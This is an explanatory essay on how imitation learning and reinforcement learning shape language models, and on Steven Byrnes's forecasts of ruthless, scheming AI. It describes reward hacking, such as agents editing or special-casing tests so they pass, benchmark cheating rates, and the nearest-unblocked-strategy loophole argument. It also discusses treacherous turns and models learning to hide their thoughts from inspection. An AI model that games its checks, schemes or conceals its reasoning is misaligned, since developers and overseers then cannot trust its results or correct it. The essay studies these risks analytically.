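# Why the split between imitation and reinforcement learning misleads forecasts about AI alignment

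## What do imitation and reinforcement learning mean for a language model?

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a machine to act. Imitation learning uses recordings of what someone else did and makes the machine more likely to do the same. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the results of the machine's own actions and makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers use both to train the language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants.

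The difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Many people expect a system trained to copy humans to be about as mild as those humans, and a system trained on rewards to exploit every flaw in the scoring. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends largely on what each kind of training actually does to a model.

### The model as a policy

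A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training a model means changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities.

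In RL, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For a language model, the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the whole output is a trajectory (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Post-Training*). For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a policy $\pi$ with weights $\theta$ gives to the whole output. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an output with a probability of 0.36.

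This holds however the weights came about. A model that has never met a reward is a policy too.

### One model, from web pages to rewards

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on an open model with 120 billion weights, documents each training stage in unusual detail.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. NVIDIA assembled 25 trillion tokens. Crawled web pages were the largest component, and the rest included code, mathematics, Wikipedia, academic text and a fair amount of material generated by other models. At each position, the model is scored on the probability it gave to the token that came next. Each update covers about 25 million tokens and shifts the weights to make those tokens slightly more probable, so the whole corpus takes roughly a million updates. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more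 questions, as in an exam paper.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but on different text. NVIDIA used more than seven million examples, mostly conversations and records of agents using tools, and computed the loss only on the assistant's tokens. After this stage the model answers questions instead of continuing them. Much of the material did not come from people, so "imitating humans" is a loose description of SFT in 2026. For the software engineering examples, NVIDIA recorded another language model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, working on real bug reports from GitHub. Some of the other models that supplied examples, such as DeepSeek-R1, had already gone through heavy RL.

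In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own responses instead of imitating supplied ones, and a program scores them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on another open model, explains that the reward comes from checking or running the output, without anyone judging it. A maths answer has to match the known solution, and code has to pass its test cases. NVIDIA trained on 21 such environments at once, though a few used softer scoring. Each step used 256 prompts with 16 responses to each, or 4,096 scored responses per update. The algorithm compares responses to the same prompt, making those that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less so. If all 16 get the same score, the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

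A separate stage covered longer software tasks. The model received a code repository and a bug report, issued commands until it had produced a change to the code, and got a reward of 1 if the tests then passed and 0 if they failed.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came last. It trains for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a reply is helpful. People compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Its prediction becomes the reward, so no person has to read the outputs during RL. NVIDIA trained its reward model on public preference datasets and some newly collected comparisons. For *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used an existing reward model and collected no human judgments of their own.

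*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Lambert, describes an older recipe without RLVR. The developers of InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used SFT on about 10,000 examples, then trained a reward model, then used RLHF. Chang and colleagues now put RLHF last because a learned reward is easier to game than a checker, and they wanted to optimize against it for the shortest time.

The stages are also starting to blur together. NVIDIA used its reward model alongside the checkers during RLVR, and for agent tasks it rewarded the model for actions that resembled an expert's recorded action, which is imitation done through RL. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on the successor models, describes an added step in which Super learns from several specialist teacher models while generating its own outputs, which is hard to classify as either imitation or RL.

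### The two objectives

Behind the engineering there are two formulas, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set side by side. Imitation solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

In words: take prompts and recorded responses from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and choose the weights that give those responses the highest average log-probability. Pretraining does this with running text in place of prompts and responses. Reinforcement learning solves

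$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

In reinforcement learning, the model responds to prompts from the dataset, and we choose the weights that give its own responses the highest average reward $r$.

The SFT and RL updates are more alike than their formulas look. Both raise the log-probability of some text, and RL multiplies the update by the reward. Jiang and colleagues rewrite SFT as a special case of RL, in which a response earns a reward only if it exactly matches the recorded one, and the reward is larger the less probable the response was. In practice, the two differ in where the text comes from and what counts as good text.

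Suppose a coding agent faces a failing test, and in its training data programmers repaired the program 99 times out of 100 and edited the test once. The imitation objective is highest when the model does each at the same rate. Suppose the model is then trained with RL, with a reward of 1 whenever the test passes, and that repairs succeed 60% of the time while edits always succeed. A policy that copies the programmers gets an average reward of 0.604, while one that always edits the test gets 1. Always editing the test therefore maximizes the RL objective, which doesn't depend on what programmers usually do.

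The policy from before a round of optimization, here the 99-to-1 copier, goes by the name of prior, base policy or reference policy. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the prior $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

If the trained agent edits the test half the time, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.01)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.99)$, about 1.61 nats, or 2.3 bits (nats use the natural logarithm, bits the logarithm to base 2). If the agent always edits the test, the divergence is $\ln 100$, about 4.61 nats. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. The divergence depends on the order of the policies, and swapping them in the half-and-half case gives 0.64 nats. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty proportional to the divergence from the reward, which keeps the policy near its prior.

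The formulas above omit the episode horizon, which is the span of actions over which a reward can give credit to earlier choices. In standard RLHF, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one response make up the entire episode, and the algorithm treats the response as a single action. The coding agent of Chang and colleagues makes tens to hundreds of tool calls before it receives a single reward. If that reward is high, training makes everything the agent did before it more probable, including opening the test file forty commands earlier.

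### Proxies and loopholes

A proxy reward is the score that training uses, such as whether a program passes its tests. The true reward is the outcome the designers wanted, a program that works. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that the two never fully coincide, because tests, scoring rubrics and reward models are all "proxies for intent, never the intent itself". Nobody can measure the true reward directly, but researchers can approximate it. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 programming tasks, lets agents work against visible tests and then runs hidden tests that combine features as a real user would. It uses the gap between the two scores to measure how far the agent has satisfied the proxy alone. The hidden tests are also a proxy, but one that the agent had no chance to work on.

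Loophole-seeking, which experimenters usually call reward hacking, means finding actions that score well on the proxy reward but defeat its purpose. Suppose a bug in the loop of a function `is_prime` makes it report 9 as prime, and a test reads `assert not is_prime(9)`. Fixing the loop earns a reward of 1, but so does the loophole of deleting the word `not` from the test. RL can reinforce the loophole without any intention to exploit it, as long as one response in a group of 16 happens to edit the test while others fail.

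Models also cheat in this way outside toy cases. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, told models to follow the written task, and counted every pass as a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave models an environment where cheating was easy and found explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Rates can be far lower under training conditions. The Qwen team found tampering with the tests' expected results in 3.69% of runs on its training tasks, and those runs passed less often than average, so trying to exploit a loophole does not always improve a model's chance of passing.

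### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained alignment concepts, argues that closing a loophole may not help for long. If a system selects $X$ because $X$ scores best, and the designers add a penalty that covers $X$, the next-best option is likely to be some $X'$ that resembles $X$ as closely as the penalty allows.

Arbital's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. As it grows more capable, it discovers that it could give people heroin. The programmers penalize that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalize every known drug, and it plans research into a new one. They ban the AI from forcibly drugging people, and it moves on to building a separate machine to do it, then to paying humans to do it, then to an advertising campaign. After each patch, the AI's behaviour looks fine until it gains more options.

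Arbital gives three conditions for the argument. The system must be searching for whatever meets its criterion. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of a forbidden action, which is true of the real world but not of tic-tac-toe. And the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value, which is not the case in chess because the rules define a win completely.

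In the `is_prime` case, a model that can't edit the test file can still add a line to the program that returns `False` for 9. The test then passes, even though the program still treats 25 as prime. Zhong and colleagues found that making tests read-only prevented edits but not this sort of special-casing. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but somewhat reduced honest performance. Their result shows that neighbouring loopholes stay open, but it doesn't show that training would push a model towards them, because they did not retrain the models.

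A training run by Chang and colleagues gives better evidence. They gave their search agent a small bonus for putting its answer in the required format, and it learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. They then removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls before any positive reward. The model could still earn the reward by answering from memory and making two incidental searches. They chose to look for that behavior in the records instead of writing another rule.

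Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied beneath the Arbital article that people would probably never build a system to maximize an explicit goal minus a list of ad hoc penalties, since such a design "looks totally doomed". Reward functions in use today do resemble a goal minus a list of penalties. The search agent's reward, for example, combines a correctness score with the tool-call rule, a deduction for malformed calls and a penalty for running out of budget. But Christiano was doubting that people would build a maximizer, and a model trained on such a reward does not necessarily maximize it.

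### What a forecaster wants to know

An alignment forecast is a prediction of how hard it will be to make future AI systems do what people intend, sometimes with a probability of disaster attached. The prediction depends largely on whether those systems will look for loopholes. If they do, a small error in a reward or an instruction becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and a model's good behaviour today is weak evidence about later models, which may find loopholes it could not. Otherwise, small errors mostly stay small and designers can correct them as they go. Forecasters cannot observe future systems, so they look for a feature of the training method that determines whether a system will look for loopholes. Some, such as the researcher Steven Byrnes, believe that feature is whether the system is trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning.

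There are three objections to using the split this way. Pretraining also optimizes a model for an objective, so if imitators are mild, it isn't because they weren't optimized. RLHF is RL by the textbook definition, and it helped produce the chatbots that people cite as examples of mildness. A model that imitates people pursuing goals may also end up pursuing goals.

Forecasts could use four variables instead of the label "imitation" or "reinforcement learning". The source of the reward determines which flaws a model can exploit, since a test suite and a reward model fail in different ways. The length of the episode determines how many steps a single reward can reinforce, and so how elaborate an exploit can get. The strength of optimization, such as the number of samples compared or training steps taken, affects whether a rare exploit turns up and how much training amplifies it. The distance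 the model moves from its prior limits how common a previously rare action can become.

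## Why do some forecasters treat the distinction as decisive?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, makes the fullest argument for treating the distinction as decisive. He studies how the brain's learning algorithms might work in a machine, and he expects this kind of AI, which he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), to eventually overtake language models. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that brain-like AGI will pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether people live or die, unless someone first makes a conceptual breakthrough in alignment. Yet he is fairly relaxed about current chatbots. He thinks Anthropic's model Claude is by and large as nice as it seems, and he finds it implausible that it is secretly scheming.

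He holds both opinions because he thinks that imitation and RL produce competence in different ways and that only imitation brings human decency with it.

### Where competence comes from

Suppose an AI founds a company and runs it well for years. Random actions would almost never achieve that, so something must explain how the AI finds actions that work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that only two explanations are plausible in practice.

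Byrnes distinguishes imitation from consequentialism. An AI that imitates predicts what a skilled human would do in its situation, and does that. A consequentialist AI, in his sense, in effect has goals and searches for actions that achieve them. He counts reinforcement learning as consequentialist, along with model-based planning, in which a program predicts the results of possible actions and picks the best.

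Byrnes thinks this kind of search makes even innocent-sounding goals ruthless. "It's good if the human is happy" turns into maximizing the probability that the human is happy, which could mean forcibly drugging them, as in Arbital's heroin example. "It's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". He points to the experience of people who built RL agents in the 2010s and watched them exploit whatever the reward allowed. One program learned to pause Tetris indefinitely so it would never lose. Byrnes worries about ruthless programs that act in the world at large, but has no objection to ones that play chess or design chips.

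Byrnes believes that human competence also comes from RL and planning, so humans look like a counterexample. His explanation is that evolution gave the brain an unusual reward function that makes kindness and fitting in feel good in themselves. Nobody knows how to write such a function for a machine, and he is researching how to do it.

### Predictions that become actions

The case for mild imitators is that pretraining makes a model more likely to output whatever token it observes next. *Foom & Doom 2* describes this as a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour, because nothing in a brain works that way. A person who hears a word still has to work out how to move her mouth to say it, and she has to want to. Seeing someone take up skateboarding makes her more likely to try it if she admires them, but less likely if she despises them.

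Byrnes also asks the reader to imagine an observer with no social instincts watching a man queue for ice cream. She learns that standing in the queue leads to ice cream, and joins it if she already wants some, but she learns nothing about what she ought to do. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to watch people in this way. It could predict them very well and still treat them as just another complicated mechanism to manipulate.

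On Byrnes's account, a pretrained model is mild because its predictions are its actions, not because it can predict humans. Human desires and habits come with the human-like text it produces. Byrnes allows for exceptions, since language models sometimes generalize in ways no human would, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats, and much of their training text is fiction or raw data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is even more pessimistic, entirely rejects the idea that language models are imitators.

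### How RLHF and RLVR change the mix

Byrnes gives an account, which he calls oversimplified, of what happens when developers continue training a model after pretraining. He divides the model's behaviour into three kinds. Some of it is nice and stays nice when circumstances change. Some is nice only until the model has an opportunity for betrayal, and alignment researchers call the switch a treacherous turn. The rest is incoherent, grumpy or otherwise unhelpful.

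A freshly pretrained model has a lot of unhelpful behaviour, but it has far more stable niceness than treachery, because people who write kindly on the internet are seldom hiding bad intentions. RLHF then selects for niceness and removes most of the unhelpful behaviour. It leaves the ratio of stable niceness to treachery unchanged, because both produce equally kind replies and so grow in proportion.

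Byrnes expects RLVR to enlarge the treacherous share at the expense of the other two, because it selects for succeeding at tasks by any means available. He relies on the theoretical argument above and on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than the previous generation. The reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can exploit a loophole in a test without waiting for a chance to turn on its users.

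Byrnes suggests thinking of RLVR as having an exchange rate, which is how much the ratio of stable niceness to treachery worsens for each gain in competence. Some early training environments had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, so fixing the bugs should improve the rate. He doesn't know whether RLVR can increase competence without worsening the ratio at all.

A toy calculation shows how much the outcome depends on whether treachery succeeds more often than niceness. Suppose stable niceness starts out 30 times as common as treachery, and each round of RLVR reweights behaviours by how often they succeed. If treacherous behaviour succeeds 66% of the time and nice behaviour 60%, the ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.1 per round, and the two are equally common after about 36 rounds. If a better checker lowers treachery's success rate to 60% as well, the ratio stays at 30 to 1 however long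 training continues.

RLHF and RLVR are both reinforcement learning, but Byrnes treats them very differently. He calls RLHF a "gentle thumb on the scale", which favours some of the model's existing habits over others while a KL penalty keeps the model near its prior. In a brain-like AGI, RL would have to build all of the system's behaviour from scratch. RLVR on a language model falls somewhere in between, and Byrnes writes that concern about scheming should rise as developers scale it up. His view therefore already allows for differences of degree in how much of a model's behaviour comes from selection for results and how much still comes from human text.

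### Counting the bits

*Foom & Doom 2* puts current models at 99% imitation on that scale, meaning that when a language model writes something skilful, it is almost entirely because a human would have written it in similar circumstances. Byrnes uses made-up figures for a model facing a difficult proof to show where such a number might come from. The gains in bits follow from his probabilities. A stage that raises the probability from $p$ to $q$ contributes $\log_2(q/p)$ bits, so each doubling adds one bit.

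| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | $10^{-50}$ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| After RLHF | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. Byrnes adds that later training probably changes the weights much less than pretraining does. RLHF uses far less compute than pretraining. RLVR uses more, but mostly to generate responses, and it makes relatively few updates. He concludes that post-training mostly promotes some pretrained patterns over others and rarely creates new ones. This is a reasonable account of where ability comes from, given his figures, though researchers dispute how much RL adds to what a base model can already do.

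It is a much worse guide to which behaviour the training selects. RLHF and RLVR together contribute only 8.2 bits, but that is enough to make a behaviour about 300 times as likely. If a pretrained model tries some exploit once in a thousand attempts, 8.2 bits would raise the rate to 30%. It would take only 6.6 bits to make the coding agent that edits the test once in 100 attempts do so every time.

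Most of the 156 bits reflect features that honest and dishonest answers share, such as grammar, notation and staying on the subject. The total also depends heavily on the answer's length. Suppose a proof twice as long starts at a probability of $10^{-100}$ and the later probabilities stay the same. Pretraining then supplies 322 of the 330 bits, or 97.5%, which makes the model look more like a pure imitator. But RL still multiplies the chance of success by 300, and the model is no safer.

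Byrnes could accept all of this, because in his own account RLVR worsens the mix while contributing very few bits. But then the 95% can't reassure a forecaster, who needs to know which behaviours RLVR reinforced with those last few bits.

### Either imitative or ruthless

Even if imitators are mild, Byrnes thinks that sticking with them can't work for long. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* considers two possibilities. Either language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case they will never get far beyond human data and superintelligence will come from another kind of AI that runs on consequentialism, or somebody finds a way for language models to get far beyond human data. Byrnes thinks the second is possible only if the models draw on the full power of consequentialism. In both cases, he argues, the superintelligence is ruthless by default. He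 expects the first but says the conclusion hardly depends on which one happens.

These forecasters rely heavily on the premise that AI can't keep advancing through imitation alone. Byrnes points out that humans have had the same brain design since the Pleistocene and invented language, science and industry without anyone supplying training data from outside. He then imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world to explore and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. To make comparable progress, the models would have to add new knowledge to their weights, and they would need some way to select which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects their errors would compound until the whole system broke down. If they kept what worked, he argues, that would be selection by consequences, which over the centuries would dilute whatever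 niceness remained from pretraining.

In the discussion below a follow-up post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that models couldn't learn a new subject just by taking notes. Imagine a model whose training text contains nothing about linear algebra, with several textbooks on the subject in its prompt. To understand a sentence about eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices, which in turn depend on further concepts. The model has a fixed number of layers in which to work all this out before it produces a token, and for the next token it starts again with the same weights. In Byrnes's view, its own notes would only add to the text it has to work through. A human student could learn the subject over weeks or months because her brain changes as she reads.

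One commenter replied that written reasoning exists to get around the limit on layers. The commenter argued that a model could write explanations suited to its own early layers, and that RL could train it to do that well. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra. Neither side had run the experiment. Anthropic's leaders are more optimistic than Byrnes about continual learning, or learning that continues after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there is some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems", and reports a prediction by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas of a satisfying solution in 2026.

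Recent mathematics gives some evidence of how far models can get from human data. In May, an OpenAI model solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* (2026) concluded that the model had cleverly combined existing ideas from several subfields without pioneering new techniques, which fits Byrnes's picture well. In August, Claude made a significant advance on the distribution of prime numbers. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* (2026) that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

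All of this makes it harder to believe that language models will stay close to what people have already written, although none of it matches the sealed box, where ideas must build on one another for centuries without human help. If the models don't stay close, the disjunction could still be true, but attention would shift to its second half and to whether a language model that learns from results has to lose the character it started with.

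### Objections and replies

The discussion below the February 2026 post is mostly about that second half. One commenter thought it more likely than not that developers could instil a good character early, keep reinforcing it, and end up with AIs that were capable consequentialists in the way good scientists and entrepreneurs are. Byrnes doubted this would survive unlimited continual learning. He argued that new knowledge needs some ground truth to keep it on track, and that this ground truth amounts to an objective, which the system ends up maximizing ruthlessly. The commenter proposed mixing character training into the continual learning permanently, so that its share never shrinks to nothing. This seems a good answer to the dilution argument as Byrnes states it, since that argument assumes that nearly all the later updates reward results alone. It leaves open what happens when character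 and results conflict.

Another commenter asked why competence should have only two sources. For instance, a system might think for a long time, write down its best conclusions and train on those. Byrnes expects such a system to train on its own mistakes and get dumber. He added that if he turned out to be wrong and it did reach superintelligence, that might be good news compared with what he expects.

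The same commenter doubted that ruthlessness is even an advantage, arguing that people are good at reading one another, that keeping up a pretence is hard work, and that evolution's pressure to seem like a good ally produced people who mostly are good allies. Overseers of AI could also inspect a model's internals and rerun it in altered situations. Byrnes acknowledged that human evolution challenges his view. A ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works for a kind one, so in principle humans who cared only about having grandchildren should have outbred people who fall in love. He answers that evolution had no way to build such a drive into the brain, and that humans plan too poorly to benefit much from it. He thinks neither limit would apply to a superintelligence. He expects that overseers who inspected a model would find scheming, but that training against what they found would teach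 the model to hide its thoughts.

The least settled part of the dispute is whether RL removes the human-like behaviour a model has learned from text. The agents Byrnes cites from the 2010s mostly had no such behaviour to lose, because they learned from reward alone. They are good evidence about RL from scratch, but weaker evidence about RL applied to a model already trained on trillions of tokens of text.

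Byrnes's overall forecast has barely changed. In an interview in early 2026, he put the probability of doom at about 90%, if he had to pick a number. But he no longer says that language models will plateau, only that they will stay weaker than human brains in certain respects, and he supposed that their current abilities would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess earlier. He also thought that the labs had learned to limit the damage RLVR did in early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, and that developers could gain some further capability from it if they were very cautious.

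Byrnes has described what would change his mind. Asked about a future in which RL dominates training and models still behave well, he answered that what matters is whether RL has diluted pretraining to the point of irrelevance, not RL's share of the compute. He would "definitely" feel confused if a company skipped pretraining, used RLVR alone and got a benign model. He would "probably" feel confused if a model stayed benign after so much RLVR that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and "maybe" if RL started producing results that the base model had a $10^{-100}$ chance of reaching, even with the cleverest sampling.

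In that last case, RL would contribute more than 300 bits. In the invented proof it contributes 8, and 7 are enough to turn a one-in-a-hundred exploit into routine behavior. Byrnes predicts that more RLVR makes things worse between those amounts, but he doesn't say how quickly.

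## Does pretraining optimize too, and for what?

In Byrnes's invented proof, pretraining supplies 156 of the 164 bits. By that measure, it is by far the strongest optimization a language model goes through. If a pretrained model is mild, the reason must be what pretraining optimizes for.

### What the loss measures

Let $p(a\mid s)$ be how often token $a$ follows the text $s$ in the corpus. The model's average loss after $s$ is

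$$-\sum_a p(a\mid s)\ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s) \;=\; H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the text, or how inherently unpredictable the text is, and the model's weights don't affect it. Lowering the loss therefore means lowering the KL divergence from the text to the model. The divergence reaches zero only when the model gives every token its true frequency. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same result for fine-tuning on demonstrations.

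This divergence takes its two arguments in the opposite order from the penalty in RLHF. In the example of the programmers who repaired the program 99 times out of 100 and edited the test once, a model that does each half the time has a loss of 0.69 nats, of which 0.06 is entropy and 0.64 is divergence (the figures are rounded). With the arguments in this order, a model that always repairs the program has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to something the programmers did. Sun calls this behaviour of the divergence mass-covering. An ideal imitator edits the test 1% of the time, and the loss pushes that rate neither up nor down.

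### Turning imitation into RL

Now suppose that training used a reward instead. The model reads $s$, samples a token, and gets a reward of 1 if the token matches the recorded one, $x$, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is $\pi_\theta(x\mid s)$, the chance of sampling the right token. The gradient, which is the direction in which training changes the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(x\mid s)=\pi_\theta(x\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x\mid s).$$

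The last factor is the pretraining gradient. At this position, RL pushes the weights in the same direction as pretraining, scaled by the probability of the right token. If that probability is 1%, the average RL step is a hundredth as large, because 99 samples in 100 get no reward. Setting the reward for a match to $1/\pi_\theta(x\mid s)$ instead of 1, and treating it as a constant when computing the gradient, cancels the probability and recovers the pretraining update exactly.

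*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this for pretraining, treating each token as a complete episode. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does so for whole responses in fine-tuning, where nobody could run the RL version in practice. If a response has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, it would sample that exact response about four times in $10^{20}$ attempts. Supervised training doesn't have to find the response by sampling, because the data already contain it.

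Dividing by the probability also changes which policy is best. With a plain reward of 1 for matching the programmers, a policy that always repairs the program matches 99% of the time, while one that copies their 99-to-1 mix matches only 98.02% of the time. The plain reward therefore favours the most common action, whereas dividing by the probability makes copying the whole mix optimal. The resulting reward is peculiar because it shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues themselves call the RL interpretation solely "a theoretical lens".

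This view does have practical uses. Wu, Zhou and colleagues multiplied each token's loss by its probability, which cancels the division by probability and takes one line of code. With this change, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model gained an average of 15.7 points across five maths benchmarks, compared with 2.1 from ordinary SFT. Wu, Wang and colleagues adjusted the implied reward during pretraining on 500 billion tokens, and found that concentrating probability on the recorded tokens gave better results in later RL. Both groups changed the reward but not the training text, and neither change gave the model anything new to exploit.

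### Turning RL into imitation

RL can also be converted into imitation. A developer can train a policy with RL, record what it does, and train a second model to reproduce the recordings. The second model is never trained on a reward, but if the first always edits the test, a faithful copy will too.

*Pre-training vs Reinforcement Learning*, a forum post, proposes deliberately pretraining a model on the outputs of an RL-trained one, in the hope of getting a capable model without values of its own. Developers would train a reasoning model with RL, then have people or another model process its successful runs and discard any that were deceptive or right for the wrong reasons. They would add the remaining runs to the pretraining corpus of a fresh model. Any gain in safety would come largely from the filter, since unfiltered runs would teach the second model the first one's exploits.

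Repeating the cycle on one model amounts to RL. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) compares STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) with REINFORCE, a standard RL algorithm. STaR samples outputs from the model, discards those with zero reward, and fine-tunes the model on the rest with the next-token loss. When rewards are 0 or 1, STaR pushes the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE, on average.

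The coding agent's repairs pass the test 60% of the time, and its edits always pass. Suppose we keep only the passing runs, retrain the model until it reproduces their mix of repairs and edits, and repeat. Each round multiplies the odds of an edit by 1/0.6. Edits rise from 1% of runs to 1.7% after one round and to half after nine, even though every update was pure imitation.

### What the algebra leaves out

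The derivation takes the text $s$ as given, but the source of $s$ makes a large difference. In pretraining, $s$ comes from the corpus. The training program appends the next token from the corpus whatever the model predicts, a practice called teacher forcing. The model's outputs therefore never change its next input, and no reward depends on their effects in the world.

Under teacher forcing, the model has to predict text that somebody else has already written. If it controlled the text, it could write one word over and over, predict each repetition almost perfectly and drive its loss towards zero, much as the Tetris program avoided losing by pausing the game. Overstating its confidence doesn't help either, since the loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Only better predictions can improve the score, which removes most opportunities to exploit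 loopholes.

Pretraining can still reward shortcuts, which lower the loss without the understanding developers hoped for. If most worked solutions in a corpus end in a whole number, a model can improve its predictions by favouring whole numbers without doing any arithmetic. It can also memorize a passage that appears many times. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li et al., 2025) cites several studies in which SFT encouraged surface-level memorization more than RL did. Shortcuts make a model unreliable on unfamiliar text, which can also be dangerous. But a model should need them less as it gets better at prediction, so they pose a different problem for forecasters from loopholes, which a model finds more of as it gets better at seeking them.

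Once the model is in use, its outputs become its inputs. An early mistake can lead it into situations its training data didn't cover, a problem Sun calls distributional shift. Its outputs then have consequences, but pretraining is over, so no update reinforces the outputs that worked.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

None of this limits how capable a predictor can become. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves, as in "8633, 89, 97". The page's author only had to multiply, but a model that has read 8633 must factor it to be confident that 89 comes next. A model that can't, and spreads its probability evenly over the 24 primes up to 89, has a loss of 3.2 nats on 89. With large enough primes, no human could make the prediction.

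Yudkowsky also gives less artificial examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, so predicting it means predicting both the experiment's outcome and what the scientist writes. A writer may spend an hour on a rap verse that the model has to predict token by token, with a limited number of layers for each token. A predictor also has to work out which mistakes a particular person will make, even though that person makes them without trying. He compares the model to an actress who can reproduce someone's errors without being as error-prone herself. He concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if models trained on it thought the way humans do.

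One commenter accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey, which means advertising a bold claim but defending only an obvious one. The obvious claim is that GPTs are trained on a prediction task, and the bold one, in the title, is that they are predictors and not imitators. Another commenter read the argument as saying only that the task leaves room for improvement beyond human ability, as chess and calculating digits of pi also do, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. That argument is sound but modest. It shows that the loss keeps rewarding better prediction past the human level, but not that training will get that far or what kind of mind would result. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly distinguishes a system's task from its nature, arguing that at the level where AI is a next-token predictor, people are predictors of sense data.

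Byrnes rejects Yudkowsky's conclusion in a footnote to *Foom & Doom 2*. He thinks Yudkowsky has in mind human prediction, where expecting something is separate from acting on it. A person who expects a colleague to make an error can decide whether to correct it, exploit it or copy it. The actress also has her own reasons for playing the part. A pretrained model's predictions are its actions, so if it expects a writer to make an error, it makes that error without a separate decision.

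The two arguments are mostly compatible, because Yudkowsky's is about how much ability prediction can require and Byrnes's is about how a prediction becomes behaviour. Even a perfect predictor, sampled on ordinary text, would write like the people it had learned to predict, mistakes included. It could also have abilities that its usual output doesn't reveal, and later RL could put them to other uses. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives reason to doubt that imitators will stay at human level, and it somewhat weakens Byrnes's claim that imitation can't take models far beyond human data. It gives much less reason to doubt that they will pick up human ways of behaving. We can't tell from the loss whether a predictor might contain goal-seeking parts, because that depends on what training builds inside the network.

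### Rewards inside pretraining

Since 2025, several groups have used RL in pretraining. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) had a model write out its reasoning before guessing the next token. The model made eight attempts at each position and received a reward of 1 for each guess that matched the text. Apart from the reasoning, this is the match reward derived above, without the division. Accuracy rose from 20.4% to 23.8% on the hardest tokens and from 41.6% to 45.1% on the easiest set tested. The pretraining was small in scale, using 4,428 competition maths problems with their solutions and a 14-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

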